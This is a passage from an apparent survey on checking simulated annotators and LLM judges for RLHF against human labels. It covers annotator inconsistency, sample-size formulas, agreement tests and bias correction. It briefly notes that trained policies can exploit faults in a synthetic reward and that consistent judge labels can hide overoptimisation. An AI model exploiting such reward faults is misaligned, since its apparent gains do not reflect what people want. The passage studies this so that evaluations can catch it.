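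As a simulated annotator, this judge has the opposite weakness to *B-Pref*'s teachers. It can learn raters' shared leanings, but averaging three ratings removes their inconsistency and disagreement. Its whole-number scale is also too coarse to distinguish between many responses. Most replies in the dataset scored 4 or 5 for toxicity and 2 or 3 for personalisation, so the judge would often give both responses in a pair the same score.

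### Which traits change the winner?

A simulator doesn't need every human trait to rank training methods correctly. It can leave out a trait that slows all methods equally, but not one that helps some methods more than others. Few experiments distinguish these two kinds of trait, because most test a new trait with only one method.

Random mistakes seem mainly to slow learning in control tasks. PEBBLE beat PrefPPO in most of Lee and colleagues' environments, and wrong labels hurt both. With the Equal teacher, PEBBLE still learned more from pairs its reward model was unsure about than from random pairs, even though the teacher called more of the uncertain pairs ties. However, mistakes can change which method wins when one exploits the reward model's errors more than another. In AlpacaFarm, best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO when GPT-4 gave consistent labels, but not when people gave the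 labels.

What people base their choices on is more likely to change which method wins, because collecting more labels doesn't always correct a wrong assumption about it. Suppose the delivery van's reward for each move changes from −1 to +1. The best policy is then to drive around forever and never arrive. But the change adds the same amount to the total rewards of any two clips of equal length. A method that assumes people compare totals therefore can't distinguish the two goals, however many labels it receives, whereas one that assumes they judge by regret can. Knox and colleagues found that in games like this, the total-reward method failed badly without a workaround, with both simulated and human labels.

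This could help explain why Yuan and colleagues' transformer reward model beat the simple network more often with crowd labels than with oracle labels. Training both reward models on labels from a regret-based teacher would be a good test.

The simulated user's behaviour can also affect which assistant looks better. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, training with the prompted role-player raised the assistant's reward in conversations with that role-player, but people liked the trained assistant no more than the untrained one. A developer who tested only with that role-player would have missed this. Testing with a different simulator would have given some warning, because the assistants trained with role-players did much worse with the simulator trained on real conversations. The assistant trained with that simulator also did well with the role-players.

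## How much human evidence is needed to check a simulated result?

A claim about people's preferences eventually needs a test with people, although comparing simulators with each other can expose some faults. The size of the test depends on the claim. About 100 items with three human labels each can be enough to check a simulator's labels, while detecting a small difference between two policies takes nearly 800 comparisons. Human answers also have faults, which limit the reliability of both checks.

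### Are human labels a sound yardstick?

Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions they have no opinion on, often by forming one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the same happens when people label data for RLHF. They looked for this in the PRISM dataset, where people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, and in the PluriHarms dataset, where 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were.

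Some people in PRISM happened to rate the same response to the same prompt more than once. The researchers found 44 cases in which these scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person probably had no real preference, and that in another 14 the person had weighed competing considerations differently each time. Because they selected only cases in which the scores differed, their analysis doesn't show how common such inconsistency is.

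PluriHarms gives a better idea of how often this happens. It includes three pairs of requests that mean much the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. However, three pairs are very few, and a single researcher judged them equivalent.

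Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects the final labels. They compared how much each person's ratings varied within one type of harm with how much they varied in random sets of that person's ratings, and split the annotators at the median of this measure. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. Removing the more inconsistent half changed whether the majority judged the prompt harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

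This is good evidence that the labels depend on who provides them, but weaker evidence that the removed labels were wrong. Keeping only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and keeping only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some of these changes probably come from drawing small samples from half the pool, and a randomly chosen half would have been a useful control. A discerning annotator can also score as inconsistent, because rating a mild privacy request low and a serious one high produces varied ratings within that type of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing annotators who score as inconsistent would produce a better reward model.

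Anyone checking a simulator should also measure how consistent the human labels are. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

Repeats also let us estimate the highest accuracy a simulator could reach. Suppose a person expresses her settled preference with probability q each time, independently. Her two answers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 75% of the time, q is about 85%, so even a simulator that knew her settled preferences perfectly would match only 85% of her labels. But repeats can't reveal that two people understand "helpful" differently, because each can be perfectly consistent.

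### What should a simulator match?

Whether an inconsistent or unusual label counts as an error depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community prefers. Or they can have the authority to decide how a system should behave, because they represent the public.

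The middle column of this table applies Coyne's distinction to simulators, which is an inference from the argument and not part of it.

| Role of the annotators | What a simulator should reproduce | Suitable human check |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgments | The designers' verdicts | Labels from the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | The fact | Labels from people with relevant expertise |
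| Evidence about a community's preferences | The share of people who prefer each response | A representative sample, keeping disagreements |
| Authority | The decision a representative group would make | A decision by such a group |

Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer response A to response B on every pair in a test. A simulator that always picks A matches every majority vote but models the community poorly, because it leaves out the 40% who disagree. If the annotators' role is to extend the designers' judgments, the split matters little, and the simulator should pick whichever response the designers would.

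These roles require different people as well as different statistics. OpenAI's researchers wrote that InstructGPT was aligned to their own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers also had to agree with its researchers on most test questions. A simulator that matches such annotators may extend the researchers' judgments well without representing the public's.

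A simulator might predict a representative group's decision, but even perfect accuracy would not give it the authority to decide for the group. Coyne discusses one compromise, Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative body chooses the principles and a language model applies them.

### How many comparisons are enough?

The 88% agreement in *PanicToCalm* came from 44 of 50 pairs. For small samples of yes-or-no data like this, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Wilson interval:

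(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of pairs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval for the 50 pairs is 76% to 94%. At the same rate, it would be 83% to 92% for 200 pairs and 86% to 90% for 800. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many labels.

Comparing two policies takes more labels, because the difference is often small. Let p now be the true share of comparisons that the better policy wins. To have an 80% chance of detecting its lead with a standard two-sided 5% test, a researcher needs about

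n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

| True win rate of the better policy | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 50 |

These figures assume that people compare the two policies directly. Many studies instead compare each policy with a common opponent, which requires more comparisons. If one policy wins 55% against the opponent and the other wins 50%, detecting the difference takes about 1,560 comparisons for each policy, or 3,120 in total. Using the same prompts for both policies can reduce this number.

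Showing that two policies are about equally good takes as much evidence as finding a difference between them. A researcher would need about 860 comparisons for an 80% chance of confirming that the win rate lies between 45% and 55%, even if the true rate is exactly 50%. A small human study that finds no significant difference therefore does not confirm a tie found in simulation.

The formulas also assume that every comparison is independent. Labels from the same person are not, because each one reflects that person's tastes. If each person gives m labels, and any two labels from one person have a correlation of r, the number of independent labels is effectively

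total labels / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Suppose 20 people each judge 39 pairs, and r, the correlation between labels from the same person, is 0.05. Their 780 labels are then worth only about 270 independent ones. More labels from the same 20 people help less and less, because the total can never be worth more than 20/0.05 = 400 independent labels. Only recruiting more people can raise that limit. Reusing a few prompts causes the same problem, because one policy may happen to be good at those prompts.

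For a claim about training methods, the number of training runs matters too. Suppose the win rate between two methods varies by about 4 percentage points across random seeds. With one run of each method, even 10,000 comparisons would leave an uncertainty of about 4 points. Dividing 780 comparisons among five pairs of runs would reduce it to about 2.5 points, including the uncertainty from the judgments.

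### Can a language model replace an annotator?

Repeatability is easy to measure, but a judge can repeat its scores and still disagree with people. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small language models score 300 responses three times each. Llama-3-8B gave identical scores all three times on 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5-7B on 92.3%. Llama was more consistent but less accurate: its scores correlated with the average ratings of nine people at only 0.275, compared with 0.340 for Qwen. Both judges are old, and a very weak model wrote the responses, so current judges may agree with people much better.

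A raw agreement rate is also hard to interpret, because people disagree with one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the language model with a human annotator instead of with perfection. Their test works as follows:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the model.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person is closer to the remaining people. A tie counts as a success for both.
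3. A statistical test determines whether the model's success rate is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the model's lower cost.
4. The researcher repeats this for each person and corrects for having run several tests.
5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose the model succeeds on 80% of items, the person on 84%, and ε is 10 points. The model's rate is 6 points above the threshold of 74% (84% minus ε), but with 100 items the uncertainty is also about 6 points, so the model does not pass. On nine of Calderon and colleagues' ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt.

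The test requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens in crowdsourced preference data. In November 2026, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, introduced a version without this requirement:

1. Collect about 100 items with at least three human labels each. It doesn't matter who provided which label.
2. Draw a random sample of the items, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each one. Measure how well the labels agree, using Krippendorff's α.
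3. Replace one of the three labels with the model's and measure agreement again.
4. Add an allowance equal to 10% of the human disagreement, which is 1 − α. If human agreement is 0.40, the allowance is 0.06, so agreement can fall to just above 0.34.
5. Repeat the draw several hundred times. The model passes if agreement stays within the allowance in at least 95% of draws.

With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When Omar and colleagues chose the best prompt for each combination, the number rose to 95. On an image dataset with known answers, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, while none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

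A model that labels at random can pass AltRA-Test when human agreement is below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell below 0.2. The test also can't detect errors that the model shares with people, or show what will happen when a policy trains on the model's labels.

A model can pass when all annotators are pooled and still match one group poorly. On a dataset about chatbot safety, Omar and colleagues found that four models passed with the pooled annotators. Only one of them also passed in each of 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

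A simulator of training labels needs a stricter version of the test. In 49 of the 71 passes, adding the model raised agreement above the human level. Higher agreement is good in a judge, but AlpacaFarm's results suggest that unusually consistent labels can hide overoptimisation. Omar and colleagues also offer an equivalence version, in which a model fails if it raises agreement by more than the allowance. This version is probably better when the simulator has to reproduce human inconsistency.

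### Correcting many synthetic labels with a few human ones

A judge that agrees closely with people can still produce false findings. Arawjo simulated experiments with no real difference to find, and standard statistical tests on the judge's scores gave false positives too often. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when agreement between judge and humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". A likely reason is that when a judge has a slight bias and little noise, its results are precise but wrong.

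*Prediction-powered inference* uses a small human sample to measure the judge's bias and remove it. For a win rate, the estimate is

people's rate + w × (judge's rate on all pairs − judge's rate on the pairs people labelled)

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the judge predicts human labels well. Suppose a judge compares policies A and B on 5,000 pairs and prefers A in 58% of them. People label a random 200 of these pairs and prefer A in 52%, while the judge prefers A in 59% of the same 200. With w = 1, the corrected estimate is 52 + 1 × (58 − 59) = 51%, so most of A's apparent lead was due to the judge's bias.

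The saving in human labels depends on how well the judge predicts individual choices. Arawjo gives the value of each human label, compared with using human labels alone, as about

1 / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's and people's labels, n is the number of human labels, and N is the total number of pairs. If people and the judge each choose A about half the time, ρ equals twice their agreement rate minus 1. The table assumes that N is much larger than n.

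| Agreement with individual human labels | ρ² | Human labels that replace 780 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.09 | 710 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 585 |
| 82% | 0.41 | 460 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 280 |

Arawjo considers a judge worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. By this rule, a judge with the 65% agreement of AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators would save too few labels to be worth using.

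People must label a random sample of the pairs, because a correction based on easy pairs won't be right for difficult ones. The sample should also cover every policy in the comparison, since the judge may be biased towards only one of them. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that researchers can use fewer labels by sampling more heavily where the model predicts human ratings poorly. The analysis then has to account for the uneven sampling.

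Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply the idea to training. Each training step uses a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model. Their method calculates one gradient from human labels (H), one from a synthetic teacher's labels on the same examples (T), and one from the teacher's labels on a much larger set (L). It then combines them:

update = a × H + b × L + (1 − a − b) × T

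With a = 1 and b = 0, only human labels count. With a = 0 and b = 1, only the large synthetic set counts. With both equal to 1, the update is H + L − T, which on average removes the teacher's bias. But full correction is noisy when human labels are scarce, so *ABC-Align* allows a to fall below 1, which leaves a fraction 1 − a of the bias. When the synthetic set is very large, the best value is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

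B is the size of the teacher's bias, n is the number of human-labelled examples in the update, and S measures the noise in the human gradient that the teacher's gradient can't predict. If B² is 1 and S is 50, the best a is 0.5 with 50 human labels and 0.91 with 500. The method estimates a suitable balance during training.

Much of the evidence for *ABC-Align* is synthetic. In one experiment, a formula with 20 features generated both the 50 "human" labels and the test answers, while a distorted version of the formula labelled 5,000 more pairs. Frankel and colleagues also trained reward models on a real preference dataset, but usually simulated the teacher by randomly reversing 5% to 20% of the dataset's labels. With 1% of the original labels and 20% of the teacher's labels reversed, *ABC-Align* reached 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for a method that always corrects the bias fully and 64%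 for the original labels alone. This is an easy test for a method meant to handle bias, because random reversals don't err in a consistent direction.

One set of results does use other reward models as teachers, and *ABC-Align* again came first. With a teacher that agreed with the dataset's labels 82% of the time, it reached 76% accuracy, compared with 66% with the human labels alone. But it also reached 71% with a teacher that agreed only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance, so part of the improvement probably has another cause. Frankel and colleagues did not ask people to compare any of the trained policies.

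### Matching the check to the claim

The tests and formulas above come from published work or standard statistics, but nobody appears to have validated a procedure for choosing among them. The table below matches checks to claims by inference from the evidence on text models, control tasks and simulated users. Its last column marks the steps that are also inferences.

| Claim | Human check | Approximate size | Steps that are inferences |
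|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator labels as people do | AltRA-Test, or its equivalence version for training labels | 100 items, three labels each, plus repeats | Including responses from late in training |
| People prefer the trained policy | Blind comparison with the starting policy | 190 comparisons for a 60% win rate, 780 for 55% | Adding a control policy trained on length or random rewards |
| Method A is better than method B with human feedback | Train both on human labels, then compare them blind | 780 comparisons for a 55% win rate, plus the training labels | Using about five runs of each method |
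| Quality rises and then falls | Blind comparisons between stages of training | 780 comparisons for each of two differences of this size | Choosing three stages: the start, the simulated peak and well past it |

Comparing synthetic labels with human labels is the cheapest check, but passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the other claims to hold. AlpacaFarm's noisy simulated annotators ranked methods well despite modest agreement with people, while some accurate reward models trained poor policies. The check should include responses from late in training, because by then the policy may have found faults in the synthetic reward that ordinary responses don't reveal.

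To check a claim about the final policy, people need to compare its responses with those of the same model before preference training. *PanicToCalm* did not include this comparison in its human evaluation. At AlpacaFarm's crowdworker prices, 780 comparisons would cost about $234, so cost is a weak reason to skip this check for simple chatbot requests.

A ranking claim is more expensive to check because people have to supply the training labels as well as judge the results. Researchers can reduce the cost by testing only the methods they are choosing between, but these should include at least one that did badly in simulation. If human training labels are too expensive, people can still compare policies trained on synthetic labels, but the conclusion then applies only to training on those labels.

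Human raters can check the shape of a simulated curve by comparing the policy at its peak with the starting policy and with a policy well past the peak. If they prefer the peak policy both times, that would confirm a rise and a fall, but not the exact location of the maximum. Locating it would take far more labels, because policies close to the maximum differ little in quality. If the true win rate between neighbouring stages were 52%, each pair would need about 4,900 comparisons.
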